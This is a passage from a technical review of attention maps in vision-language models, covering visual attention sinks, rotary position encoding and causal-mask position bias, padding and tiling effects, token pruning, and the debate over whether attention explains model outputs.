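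The word tests also contradict each other less than they seem to. Fan and colleagues compared image tokens with the backbone's vocabulary before the first layer and found that encoder sinks were closest to the meaningless fragment "igh". Luo and colleagues decoded the tokens after the last layer, and the layers could turn information in an unfamiliar form into a recognisable word.

The conflict over attention is harder to resolve. A token cannot both receive seven times the usual attention and be largely ignored, unless the difference in thresholds, layers or queries explains the conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues note that *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (2026), by Choi, Kim and colleagues, also separates sinks that form in the encoder from those that form in the language model. They also mention another explanation, based on rotary position encoding, which the next section discusses.

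Fan and colleagues found that backbone sinks were already similar across pictures when they entered the backbone, with cosine similarities above 0.95. The feed-forward network of the second layer then turned them to point in almost the same direction as the start marker. Skipping that network for these tokens prevented the alignment, but the benchmark average stayed at 52.8. Removing the backbone sinks altogether gave 52.7, and the attention they had received shifted to text sinks in the system prompt.

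### A shared key direction

Large entries and large norms do not identify sinks in every model, but Zhang and colleagues found a feature in the keys that does. They counted an image token as a visual sink if it passed their 100-fold cut-off and lay outside the box around the object in question. For each model, they examined the layer with the strongest sinks, excluding the first quarter of the layers. In seven of the ten models, the sinks in that layer together received more than 15% of the in-image attention.

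They rated each feature by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sink above a random other image token. On the percentage scale used here, 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation:

| Feature of the image token | Mean AUC over seven models | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Large hidden vector | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Small value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Small key vector | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Similar scores from all question tokens | 78.4 | 65.0 |
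| Cosine with the text sink's key | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Centred cosine with the text sink's key | 99.9 | 99.0 |

The centred cosine measures whether an image token's key kⱼ points in the same direction as the text sink's key kₜ, after subtracting the average image key k̄ from both:

cⱼ = (kⱼ − k̄) · (kₜ − k̄) / (‖kⱼ − k̄‖ ‖kₜ − k̄‖)

Zhang and colleagues compute this for each group of heads that share keys and average the results. Subtracting k̄ matters when all image keys have a large component in common. For example, let the average image key k̄ be (10, 0) and the text sink's key be (10, 5). Before subtraction, an ordinary image key of (10, −1) has a cosine of 0.85 with the text sink's key, and an image sink's key of (10, 4) has a cosine of nearly 1. After subtraction, the ordinary key has a cosine of −1 and the image sink's key has a cosine of 1.

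The alignment explains why a sink receives attention regardless of the question. If nearly every query has a high dot product with the text sink's key, those queries will also tend to have high dot products with other keys that point in the same direction. Replacing the question with a generic prompt left the set of late-layer sinks mostly unchanged, with overlaps of 0.73 to 0.92 (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set).

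Zhang and colleagues edited keys in four models on 20 pictures to test whether the direction causes the attention. In the three models with a Qwen3 backbone, removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys reduced their share of in-image attention to zero, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. When they copied the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 95% to 97% of the in-image attention, compared with at most 9% when given a random key of the same length.

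The fourth model, Pixtral-12B, needed a modified test. Its ordinary image keys point away from the text sink, so a key with no component in that direction would still stand out. Setting the component to zero only halved the sink's share, but setting it to the median of the image keys removed that share completely. With this correction, the copied key attracted 91% of the in-image attention and the random key 1%.

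The backbone seems to be the main reason some models have strong sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder, but the older model has a Qwen2.5 backbone and the newer one a Qwen3 backbone. On the same photographs, sinks held 2% of the in-image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the models also differ in generation and training. Model size matters too, as sinks held 66% in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 12% in the 2-billion-parameter version.

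The picture and the encoder alone cannot explain a peak that appears in only one of the two InternVL models. The newer model could still have learned a shortcut that the older one didn't, but the alignment with the text sink's key explains the peak more directly. It is unclear why a particular image token acquires that key. The content of its patch could contribute, so the peak's location may depend on the picture even if the attention has little to do with what the patch means.

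### Removing sinks from the map

Zhang and colleagues used the key direction to remove sinks from all layers. Their edit applies to image tokens with a centred cosine above 0.5. Let u be the text sink's key scaled to length 1. The edit changes each selected key only along u:

kⱼ ← kⱼ − (kⱼ · u − median of kₘ · u) u

The median is over all image tokens m. For example, if a sink's key has a component of 6 along u and the median is −1, the method subtracts 7u from the key. The edit does not change queries or values, so the token keeps its content and loses only the part of its key that made it a sink. If more than 2% of the image tokens in a layer exceed the cut-off, the method does not edit that layer.

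In the four models with strong sinks and full attention, the map changed far more than the answers:

| Model | Largest in-image share | Top token on the object | Text sink's share of attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% |
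| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the attention as borrowed because it went back to the text sink instead of spreading over the image. The object received no more attention than before, but it became the brightest spot in many pictures because the sinks no longer received more attention than it did.

The answers also stayed the same in at least 94% of cases. The probabilities for the first word of the answer had a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.004 nats, where zero means that two distributions are identical. In InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, the difference was similarly small across up to 192 tokens of reasoning.

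The sinks matter so little because of their value vectors, which were less than a tenth as long as the median image value and pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's value. In the layer where they were strongest, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the in-image attention, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the attention output. Removing this contribution barely changed the output's direction (the cosine between the outputs with and without it was at least 0.98).

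In these four models, then, the brightest patch could lie on a copyright notice even if the notice had little effect through that token. Blacking out other parts of the map and leaving the peak would keep almost the least informative part. But the edit doesn't test whether the notice affected the answer through other tokens.

Deleting the brightest patches from a map is not a good substitute for the key edit. Zhang and colleagues tried removing every image token above 100 times its uniform share. In the Qwen3 models with strong sinks, the brightest remaining token fell on the object much less often than after the key edit. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, 85% of the tokens above this threshold were on the object, so deleting them mostly removed relevant content.

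How strongly sinks affect an attention map also depends on the layer and head. In the unedited Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest token was on the object in 80% of pictures in the best layer, but never in the layer with the strongest sinks. Heads that gave most of their image attention to sinks gave the object less than its uniform share, which is what it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. Heads with weaker sinks gave the object 10 to 30 times its uniform share.

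Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, report a similar pattern. In one example, the middle layers attended to a menu board when the question was about the price of an espresso, and to a clock when it was about the time. In the early and late layers, attention peaked in almost the same places for both questions. Song and Yoo treat the strongest 5% of image tokens in each layer as sinks, a looser definition than a hundredfold share, so their early-layer peaks may not be the tokens that Zhang and colleagues removed.

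In one practical test, attention sinks did little harm inside the model but misdirected a procedure that relied on its attention map. When a model became uncertain during its reasoning, Zhang and colleagues had it zoom in on the region with the most attention. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the region chosen from the raw map missed the object in 78% of cases, while the region from the edited map missed it in 10%. Across all the models and benchmarks where they compared the two maps, zooming in raised accuracy by 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the edited one.

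The edit can also create a peak. In layer 2 of Qwen3-VL-2B, it moved the keys of some weakly aligned tokens to the median, which produced a new concentration at nearly 1,000 times the uniform share. Accuracy on V* fell from 68% to 61%. Limiting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers brought accuracy back to 65%, close to the 66% of a second run without any edit. Researchers who clean a map this way therefore still need to check that the model's output has stayed the same.

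### When the text sink is out of reach

Gemma-4 has similar peaks, but its image sinks matter to the computation. Most of its layers use a sliding window, so each token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. A picture takes up about 1,080 tokens, so in these layers a question placed after the picture cannot attend to the text before the picture, including the text sink. A few image tokens then receive 63% to 81% of the attention to the image. In the seven or eight layers with full attention, no image token receives a large share.

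Zhang and colleagues suggest that the image sinks take the place of the text sink. To test this, they reduced the image to 261 tokens so the whole input fitted inside the window. In the sliding-window layers, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Text before the image, previously outside the window, received 37–49%. The strongest image token lost at least two thirds of its attention.

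This supports part of the explanation. Image tokens evidently received attention that would have gone to earlier text if the model could reach it. But that attention spread over the earlier text, and the usual text sink received little of it. Shrinking the picture also made it coarser, which could have affected the result. In two of the three Gemma-4 models, the image token with the most attention kept about the same share of in-image attention, so a map with automatic colour scaling might still have shown a bright peak.

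The sinks in Gemma-4 have values of normal size, unlike those in the other models. In the layer where the sinks were strongest, their contribution was 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the whole attention output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. Removing the sinks' contribution changed the output's direction substantially. The cosine between the original and changed outputs was 0.67 in the 12B model and 0.02 in E2B, the smallest model.

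The effect on answers is less certain. Applying the key edit to Gemma-4-12B shifted its first-word probabilities by 0.53 nats on V*, over a hundred times as much as in Qwen3-VL-8B, but by only 0.002 on another benchmark. Zhang and colleagues have not found the reason. The edit also left the peaks mostly intact, so it can't show what would happen if the sinks disappeared. The peaks remained because the centred cosine does not identify Gemma-4's sinks well. In E2B, it separates sinks from other tokens with an AUC of 99, but only 7% of the top-ranked tokens are sinks.

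Gemma-4 nevertheless shows that sinks are not always inert. Deleting one of its sink tokens could change the answer even if the patch's content had nothing to do with the attention it received. A large value vector also does not necessarily describe the patch. Fesser and colleagues found peaks in DINOv2 whose large values mostly supplied something common to all images. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this is true of Gemma-4.

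### Objects that are not in the picture

The same softmax constraint has a different effect in open-vocabulary detectors. These models take an image and the names of objects, and draw boxes around the objects they find. In some, such as Grounding DINO and LLMDet, image tokens attend to the words of the prompt early on, so later layers process a mixture of both. Others process the image and text separately and compare the results at the end.

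In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) found that early mixing leads to many confident detections of absent objects. Given a photograph of a golden retriever and the word "tractor", Grounding DINO drew a box around the dog and labelled it a tractor. At an ordinary confidence threshold, one version of LLMDet averaged 2.4 false detections per absent object per picture. An observer might conclude that the training data linked dogs with tractors.

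Ruis and colleagues trace the problem to the image tokens' attention. In the simplest case, "tractor" is the only word an image token can attend to, so softmax gives it a weight of 1 however badly it matches. Every part of the picture then takes in information about tractors. Adding "grass" to the prompt for a picture with grass in it usually removed the false tractor, but adding the names of more absent objects did not help.

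These detectors spread irrelevant class information over many image tokens rather than concentrating attention on a few background patches. Training does little to discourage this, because the training pictures almost always contain at least one of the named objects, and the model only has to keep the irrelevant information weaker than the information about that object. When a picture contains none of the named objects, only the irrelevant information is left. The training data therefore contributes to the error because it has too few pictures without any of the named objects, not because tractors appear next to dogs.

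Ruis and colleagues therefore added neutral tokens to the prompt as artificial sinks and discarded any box that the model assigned to them. If "tractor" is the only word in the prompt, adding a neutral token that scores 3 higher reduces the weight on "tractor" from 100% to about 5%. They raised the confidence threshold until only one false detection remained per 20 prompts for an absent object, then measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. For the smallest LLMDet, the added tokens raised average precision from 0.140 to 0.326 without retraining.

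Detectors that compare image and text only at the end were less affected. One of them, OV-DINO, scored 0.316 at the same rate of false detections, not far below the 0.349 it reached with no limit on false detections. The contrast supports the explanation based on early mixing, although the detectors also differ in other ways. Ruis and colleagues' account of how later layers turn the mixed information into a confident box remains a hypothesis.

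## Effects of token position, image order and padding

Attention can also depend on where a patch lies in the image. If a model attends more to the bottom of every picture, a copyright notice in the lower left corner will look important regardless of its content.

### From a grid to a sequence

The language model backbone takes its input as a sequence, so the patches need an order. Most models use the reading order of English, from left to right along the top row, then along the second row, and so on. On LLaVA-1.5's grid of 24 by 24, the patch in row r and column c, both counted from 0, gets the position number 24r + c. If the question starts right after the image, its first token has position 576:

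| Patch | Position | Distance to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 576 |
| Top right | 23 | 553 |
| Bottom left | 552 | 24 |
| Bottom right | 575 | 1 |

The distance depends almost entirely on the row. Crossing the picture from left to right changes it by 23, while moving down one row changes it by 24. Vertically adjacent patches are therefore 24 positions apart, but the last patch of a row is only one position before the first patch of the next row, which is on the opposite side of the picture.

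### Rotary position encoding

The dot product of a query and a key does not depend on where the two tokens are. Most current backbones add this information with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with their position. RoPE treats the d entries of a vector as d/2 pairs and turns pair i of a token at position p by the angle pθᵢ, where

θᵢ = b^(−2(i−1)/d)

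and the base b is often 10,000. The first pair turns fastest and the last one slowest. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, only the distance m − n affects the rotation:

s(m, n) = (1/√d) Σᵢ ‖qᵢ‖ ‖kᵢ‖ cos((m − n)θᵢ + φᵢ)

Here qᵢ and kᵢ are the two vectors' ith pairs, and φᵢ is the angle between them before the rotation.

This formula does not guarantee that nearby tokens score higher. For example, a pair with θᵢ = 0.01 and φᵢ = 0 contributes 97% of its maximum for the bottom left patch, at a distance of 24, and 87% for the top left patch, at 576, but −100% for a patch near the middle of the picture, at 314. This pair alone would favour the top and bottom over the middle. The pairs turn at different speeds, so they lose alignment as distance grows, and scores decay with distance only if many pairs start out aligned.

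Li and Zhang (2025), in *ID-Align*, examined whether attention scores fall with distance in practice. The original argument for decay was that an upper limit on the score falls with distance, but the actual score can be far below that limit. Other researchers had shown that if queries and keys are random vectors centred on zero, the expected score is zero at every distance. Li and Zhang point out that with other averages, the expected score can rise or fall with distance. They took queries and keys from language models processing text and increased the distance between them while keeping the vectors fixed, and the average score fell. This supports decay for text, but the keys of image tokens may have a different average, so the result does not establish decay across a picture.

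### How strong is the pull towards the bottom?

Two recent studies use RoPE's decay to explain why attention concentrates at the bottom of images. In *MCA-LLaVA*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged the "information flow" from image tokens to question tokens in LLaVA-1.5 over 3,000 questions from POPE. The flow was dense in the lower right of the image and sparse almost everywhere else, which they attribute to RoPE rather than anything the model learned in training. In *ASAP*, Pathak and Han (2026) give the same explanation and illustrate it with a photograph of a car park. A model that kept only the most-attended image tokens retained the bottom of the picture and, when asked how many cars there were, missed a third car in the distance.

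Attention decay with distance explains a bright bottom edge better than a bright corner. The bottom left patch is 24 positions from the question, and the patch directly above the bottom right corner is 25 away. If decay were the only cause, the bottom left patch would be slightly the brighter of the two, so the concentration in the lower right must have another cause as well.

MCA-LLaVA numbers the patches inwards from the four corners, which reduces the largest difference between two patches from 575 to 22. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy on POPE improved by 6.7%. Because they also changed the causal mask, the improvement does not show that decay was the problem.

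Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, measured the size of the effect. They averaged LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to each image token over many questions and fitted the curve

f(x) = μe^(σx)

where x runs from 0 for the first image token to 1 for the last, and σ measures how strongly attention favours late tokens. Across four benchmarks and four ways of computing the attention, σ was between 0.70 and 1.52. The last image token thus received 2.0 to 4.6 times as much attention as the first.

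Even with σ = 1.52, the last token gets only about twice its uniform share. A smooth trend of this size cannot explain an isolated peak at a hundred times the uniform share, so it is a poor explanation for the visual sinks in Qwen3-VL. The trend could still produce a bright bottom edge on a map with automatic colour scaling. It is also an average, and may be much stronger in individual heads or pictures.

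### What the causal mask adds

The causal mask also makes position matter. Before the softmax, it adds a number to each score:

Mᵢⱼ = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

The exponential of −∞ is zero, so no token can attend to a later one. Inside the backbone, the top left patch therefore receives no information from the rest of the picture, and the bottom right patch can receive it from every other patch.

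Early tokens have an advantage of their own. Suppose three tokens spread their attention evenly over everything the mask allows. In the first layer, the third token gets a third of its input from each token. By the second layer, the second token already contains information from the first. The first token's share of what reaches the third token is now

1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) ≈ 61%

compared with 28% for the second token and 11% for the third. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a simplified transformer with a causal mask, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

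They also analyse how the mask interacts with RoPE. If the model uses only the most slowly turning pair, with angle θ, the influence of a token at distance x after t layers is of the order of

C(t + x, x) · e^(−cx²θ²)

where c is a constant. The first factor is a binomial coefficient that counts the routes from one token to the other. It grows with distance and depth, so it favours early tokens. The second factor is the decay, which favours near ones. With θ around 1/10,000, a distance of 575 gives x²θ² ≈ 0.003, so the decay across LLaVA-1.5's image would be tiny unless c were large. The stronger trend that Zhao, Yuan and colleagues measured would then have to come from faster pairs or from something other than RoPE.

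In experiments with small networks and short sequences, deeper networks were more biased towards early items, and RoPE reduced this bias. The training data had no position bias, so the bias came from the networks' design. The theory omits residual connections and feed-forward networks, and the first token in a vision-language model's sequence is normally text, so the theory is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

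An attention map from one layer shows only that layer's weights. Decay could make the bottom of the picture brighter in every layer's map while the top has more influence on the answer through other tokens.

### Accuracy at nine positions

If decay determined what the model can use, questions about the bottom of a picture would be easier, and the difference would grow with the number of image tokens. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*. They placed each of 10,000 captioned pictures in a three-by-three grid with eight unrelated ones and moved it through all nine cells. They asked the models whether any picture in the grid matched the caption.

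The matching picture was always present, so accuracy is simply how often a model answered yes. A general tendency to say yes would affect all nine cells, however, so differences between cells still show an effect of position. Averaging the reported accuracies by row gives:

| Model | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 75.0% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma3n-E4B | 90.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
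| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.9% | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.3% | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2% | 83.0% | 83.3% |

Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better towards the bottom. Three other models did about two to six percentage points better on the top row than on the bottom row, the opposite of what decay predicts.

Zhu and colleagues then varied the resolution of the images given to Qwen2.5-VL, and the pattern across the nine cells hardly changed. At lower resolutions, where the image has fewer tokens and every distance is shorter, the bias at the far positions was even worse.

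This result is weaker evidence against decay than it seems, because Qwen2.5-VL gives each image token separate row and column numbers instead of counting through the whole grid. On a 30 by 30 grid, the top left patch is about 30 steps from the question in each direction rather than 900, so adding tokens lengthens the distances much less than in LLaVA-1.5. Lowering the resolution also removes detail, which could make some positions harder for reasons unrelated to decay. The test would be more informative on a model that numbers its patches consecutively, row by row.

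The vision encoder does not seem to cause the differences. When Zhu and colleagues pasted a picture onto a white background in each of the nine cells, its features were about equally similar to its caption in every cell. They attribute the differences to the causal mask, which prevents early image tokens from using information from later parts of the picture. That would suggest that the top row should do worse, but it often did best. Wu and colleagues' theory, in which early tokens have an advantage, fits these models better, although neither explanation accounts for all five models.

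Zhu and colleagues tried to restore the missing context by adding the average of all image tokens to each token, adding more to tokens that resembled the average less. Accuracy on the grids rose in every model, including from 70.8% to 80.8% in LLaVA-v1.6, and usually varied less between cells. But the modified models had also received extra fine-tuning, and a stronger tendency to answer "yes" would also raise accuracy on this test. LLaVA-v1.6 gained only 0.4 points on POPE, where some correct answers are "no".

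These accuracy tests are compatible with the attention measurements. LLaVA-1.5 can attend more to the bottom of an image while a related model answers better about the top, because a text token's attention in one layer is only one way the image affects the answer.

### Pruning that kept the bottom of the image

Token pruning makes models faster by discarding image tokens partway through the backbone, usually those that receive the least attention from the text. FastV, a widely used method from 2024, ranks image tokens after an early layer by the attention they receive from the last text token. Ranking tokens this way assumes that attention measures importance, an assumption that someone looking for bias in an attention map might also make.

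*Feather the Throttle* (Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy, 2024) applied attention-based token pruning to a model with a SigLIP encoder and a Llama 2 backbone, discarding 75% of the image tokens after the third layer. The remaining tokens were on average 80.7% of the way down the picture. Keeping only the bottom quarter would have given an average of 87.5%, and keeping tokens spread evenly down the picture would have given 50%.

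Performance fell by 86% to 91% on tasks that require locating an object and by 42% on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, but by less than 8% on most other benchmarks. Many benchmark questions can evidently be answered without the missing part of the picture. Information from the top of the picture could instead have already reached the remaining tokens, but performance changed little when Endo and colleagues removed the discarded tokens before the backbone could process them. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a map has identified the important regions.

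The selection improved with depth. After layer 16, the kept tokens clustered around the object in question and pruning caused little loss. Endo and colleagues also tried other rules for choosing tokens after earlier layers. The scores are averages over four tests of locating objects:

| Tokens kept | After layer 3 | After layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention | 5.9 | 23.3 |
| Highest attention, calculated without RoPE | 16.7 | 27.3 |
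| Evenly spaced over the picture | 28.0 | 30.3 |
| Attention without RoPE, plus some evenly spaced tokens | 27.2 | 35.6 |

Leaving RoPE out of the ranking nearly tripled the score after layer 3, which is good evidence that RoPE contributed to the poor selection in this model. But the corrected ranking still did worse than an evenly spaced grid, which ignores attention. Someone reading maps from such an early layer would learn little about which parts of the picture matter, even after correcting for position.

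Zhao, Yuan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of removing RoPE from FastV's ranking on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the average over ten benchmarks fell from 59.6 to 58.4. The score on VQAv2, a benchmark of general questions about photographs, fell by 3.5 points, whereas Endo and colleagues had found a gain of 3.2. The two studies used different models, and a backbone trained with RoPE never uses scores calculated without it, so those scores may be unreliable in ways that vary between models. RoPE could still contribute to the preference for the bottom of the image, because a ranking can lose that preference and still choose the wrong tokens. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues argue that part of the preference comes from training language models to predict the next word, for which recent words are often the most useful.

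Their own correction divides each token's attention by the fitted curve:

âⱼ = aⱼ / f(j/n)

where n is the number of image tokens. It does not assume any particular cause. With 128 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 image tokens left, this raised FastV's average from 59.6 to 61.7. The correction also shows how pruning can amplify a moderate trend. On VQAv2, σ was 0.91 for FastV's attention but 2.56 for how often it kept each token. The last token received about 2.5 times as much attention as the first, but FastV was about 13 times as likely to keep it.

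### Padding

LLaVA-1.5 needs square images, so it pads other pictures along their shorter dimension. For a 3:2 photograph, a third of the square is padding. In landscape format, the photograph fills 16 of the 24 rows of image tokens, with four blank rows above it and four below, so 192 tokens cover only padding.

Padding tokens can attract a lot of attention. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues found that padded patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B had unusually large entries in certain dimensions, as visual sinks do, and that pruning methods often kept them. In one example, the model was asked to read a ruler. The pruning method kept padding at the bottom of the image and discarded the patches with the digits 2, 3 and 4, and the model then answered incorrectly.

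The researchers filled the padding strips in four ways to test whether their colour caused the sinks. The sinks stayed in the padding when it had an average colour, a constant colour or random noise, but moved to background areas inside the picture when the strips held mirrored parts of the photograph. FastV's average over three benchmarks varied only from 62.0 to 62.3 across the fillings, but rose to 64.2 when the researchers set the attention on padding to zero. Mirrored padding therefore moved the sinks but did little for FastV's score, which suggests that the model puts surplus attention on whatever uninformative patches are available.

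Correcting for position alone raised the same average from 62.0 to 64.0, and applying both corrections raised it to 64.6. The combined gain was much smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The corrections probably fix some of the same mistakes, since padding under a landscape photograph is also at the end of the sequence.

Attention to padding can mislead a viewer even when it has no effect on the answer. Stretching the full 24 by 24 map over the original landscape photograph places the four rows of bottom padding over the lowest sixth of the picture. A peak on blank padding could then appear to fall on a copyright notice. The map should either be shown over the padded image or leave out exactly those four rows.

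A model can also learn to rely on padding as a shortcut, as Lapuschkin and colleagues found with an aeroplane classifier. An attention peak on padding could therefore come from either such a shortcut or an attention sink.

### Tiles and windows

Models that accept larger images often avoid some padding but introduce other position effects. The LLaVA versions that cut a large image into tiles put a thumbnail of the whole image first in the sequence. Separator tokens aside, the top left token of the large version comes directly after the thumbnail's bottom right token, but 576 positions after the thumbnail's top left token, which shows the same part of the image. If attention decays with distance, the large version's top left token will favour the thumbnail's bottom right corner over the matching top left one.

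Li and Zhang trained models in which each token of the large version of an image had the same position number as its counterpart in the thumbnail. In one example, where the question included the words "each pair", attention to the thumbnail missed both the matching text in the picture and the relevant object under the original numbering, but fell on the matching text under the new one. The models also improved on several benchmarks, including a 6.09% gain on questions about relations. This is evidence that position numbers can affect what an attention map highlights, although the maps are individual examples and come from separately trained models.

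The encoder processes each tile separately, so an attention peak at a fixed position can appear in several tiles. SigLIP tends to have one in the bottom left corner. With four tiles, a map of the encoder's attention could show this peak in four places, including the centre of the picture, which is the bottom left corner of the upper right tile. An object that crosses a tile border also reaches the encoder in separate parts.

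Qwen2.5-VL processes the whole picture at once but, in most layers of its encoder, limits attention to windows of 8 by 8 patches. Patches on opposite sides of a window border cannot exchange information directly in those layers. A bright region on an encoder map could therefore end in a straight line at a window border, regardless of what the picture shows there. In most layers of Gemma-4's language model, a sliding window blocks attention beyond a fixed distance instead of letting it weaken gradually.

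### Position preferences learned from data

The preferences described so far could arise without any regularity in the pictures, but models could also learn preferences from their training images. Photographers usually put their subject in the middle, so a model could learn to favour that area. Wu and colleagues show with artificial data that networks can learn position preferences, and that the same data can produce different biases in different designs. When the correct answer was always at the beginning or end of the training sequences, networks with RoPE learned to favour both ends, while networks that had only the causal mask learned to favour just the beginning.

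A preference for the centre is harder to establish for photographs. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the centre cell had the highest accuracy in only one of the five models, Gemma3n, and in LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL3 no cell did worse than the centre. This suggests that if the models do look at the centre first, doing so does not generally make them more accurate there. However, the test measured answers rather than attention, and its grid of nine unrelated pictures is very different from an ordinary photograph.

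Centred subjects can also cause attention peaks at the border even if the model has learned nothing about borders, as Darcet and colleagues suggested for high-norm tokens. If so, moving the subject to one side should move these peaks, whereas a peak tied to a position number should stay in place.

A learned position preference need not reflect an imbalance in the training data. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) showed this in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* by training small models on fully known data to match pictures with captions, as CLIP does. Each picture was a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, and a caption might describe object 17 as being on the left of object 19. In two-object pictures, every pair appeared in both orders equally often, so neither side was more informative.

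With enough different objects in training, the models could also tell left from right for pairs they had never seen. Yamamoto and colleagues examined a simplified model with one layer and four attention heads. One head mostly attended to the object on the right, whichever object it was, and the other three tended to favour the left. To find the cause, they split each token's input vector into a part for its content, E, and a part for its position, P. The main term of the attention scores then has four parts:

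(E + P)W(E + P)ᵀ = EWEᵀ + EWPᵀ + PWEᵀ + PWPᵀ

where W combines the matrices for queries and keys. The second part, which compares the content of the query token with the position of the key token, rose or fell steadily from one side of the picture to the other. When the researchers removed it, accuracy on unseen pairs dropped to about 50%. The model still recognised which two objects were present but could only guess their order.

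The model had learned to attend more to one side because the task required it to tell the sides apart. The important objects in the training pictures were not usually on the right, but someone who saw only the map of the right-favouring head might have concluded that they were. Averaging the heads could have hidden the pattern, since different heads favoured different sides.

Yamamoto and colleagues found the same kind of gradient in pictures of 4 by 4 pixels, where the model reached 98% accuracy on unseen pairs. Their main experiments use learned position vectors instead of RoPE, and they leave open whether large models trained on natural photographs develop such gradients.

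## Whether the model uses the region it attends to

Even if the bright patch on the copyright notice shows the model's real attention, and the attention follows the notice when someone moves it, the argument that the peak reveals biased data still requires its third premise, that the model's answer depends on the corner. Researchers call a map faithful if it marks the regions on which the output depends. An attention map can be unfaithful because it leaves out the value vectors, and because later layers can override what attention has collected.

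### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. One layer of attention weighed the words before the network gave its answer. They compared the attention weights with gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each word would change the output, and frequently found no correlation. They also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that the weights do not explain the prediction if the network could have reached it while attending to other words.

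Different attention maps can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 2, although they put weight on entirely different tokens. The weights of a head in LLaVA-1.5 can change in many more ways without affecting its output, because the head combines 576 image tokens whose values have only 128 entries each.

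Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search had treated each weight as a free number. In a working network, the weights come from parameters that training adjusts together with the rest of the model, so the network might never produce the alternative weights. They proposed four tests:

1. Replace the learned weights with equal ones. On some datasets this hardly affected accuracy, so attention could not explain much there in the first place.
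2. Train the same network from several random starting points, to see how much its attention varies anyway.
3. Train a second network to give the same predictions as the first while attending as differently as possible.
4. Insert the attention weights from each network into a simple model that processes every word separately. The ordinary weights helped this model more than the deliberately different ones, which suggests that they contain real information about which words matter.

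The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights "largely" fail as explanations, which leaves room for exceptions, and they did not treat gradients as ground truth. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) sums up Wiegreffe and Pinter's view as attention being "an explanation, not the explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that alternative weights sometimes exist, and claimed only that the earlier experiments had not disproved attention's usefulness.

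In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argued that the formal case against using attention weights as explanations is wrong. They extract the part of the attention matrix that affects the result, which they call efficient attention, and report that it gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for the output in language tasks that require context. This doesn't show that an ordinary attention map explains the output, because the map still includes the part they remove.

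The fact that other attention weights could produce the same output is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the region where its attention peaks. A model with the weights (0, 1, 0) takes its output from the second token, even if other weights would have given the same output. To find out whether a peak matters, researchers have to change what the model receives from that region and measure how the answer changes.

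### Sharp attention and correct answers

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common belief that an answer is more trustworthy when the attention map is sharp. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged attention over the heads and the answer tokens, scaled it to sum to one over the image, and computed its entropy:

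H = −Σⱼ rⱼ log rⱼ

where rⱼ is the in-image share of token j. The entropy is zero if one token has all the attention and largest if every token has the same share. They also counted how many separate clusters the strongest attention formed on the image grid.

Neither the number of clusters nor entropy predicted whether the answer was right. Over 3,090 questions, their correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012. But hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

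Both results can hold because the correlation compares different questions with one another, while hiding patches compares the same questions with and without part of the image. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, half with sharp attention maps and half with diffuse ones, and get 400 of each half right. If hiding the most-attended patches reduces this to 350 in each half, accuracy falls by ten percentage points, but the correlation between sharpness and correctness is zero before and after.

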